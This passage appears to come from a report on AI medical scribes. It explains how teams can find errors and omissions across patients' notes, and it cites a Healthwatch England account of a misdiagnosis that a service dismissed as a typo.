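The team also has to check whether the scribe made the same mistake with other patients. A search of recent notes can find a confused drug name, but an omission leaves no wrong text to search for. If the scribe left out an allergy, the analyst could list patients whose older records mention one but whose AI-drafted notes do not.

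Patients need an easy way to report errors and an honest answer when they do. Healthwatch England quotes the healthcare worker who found a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. The service eventually corrected it but told them it was a typo, and they described the experience as very traumatising. Calling it a typo also made it less likely that anyone would check other patients' notes for the same error.
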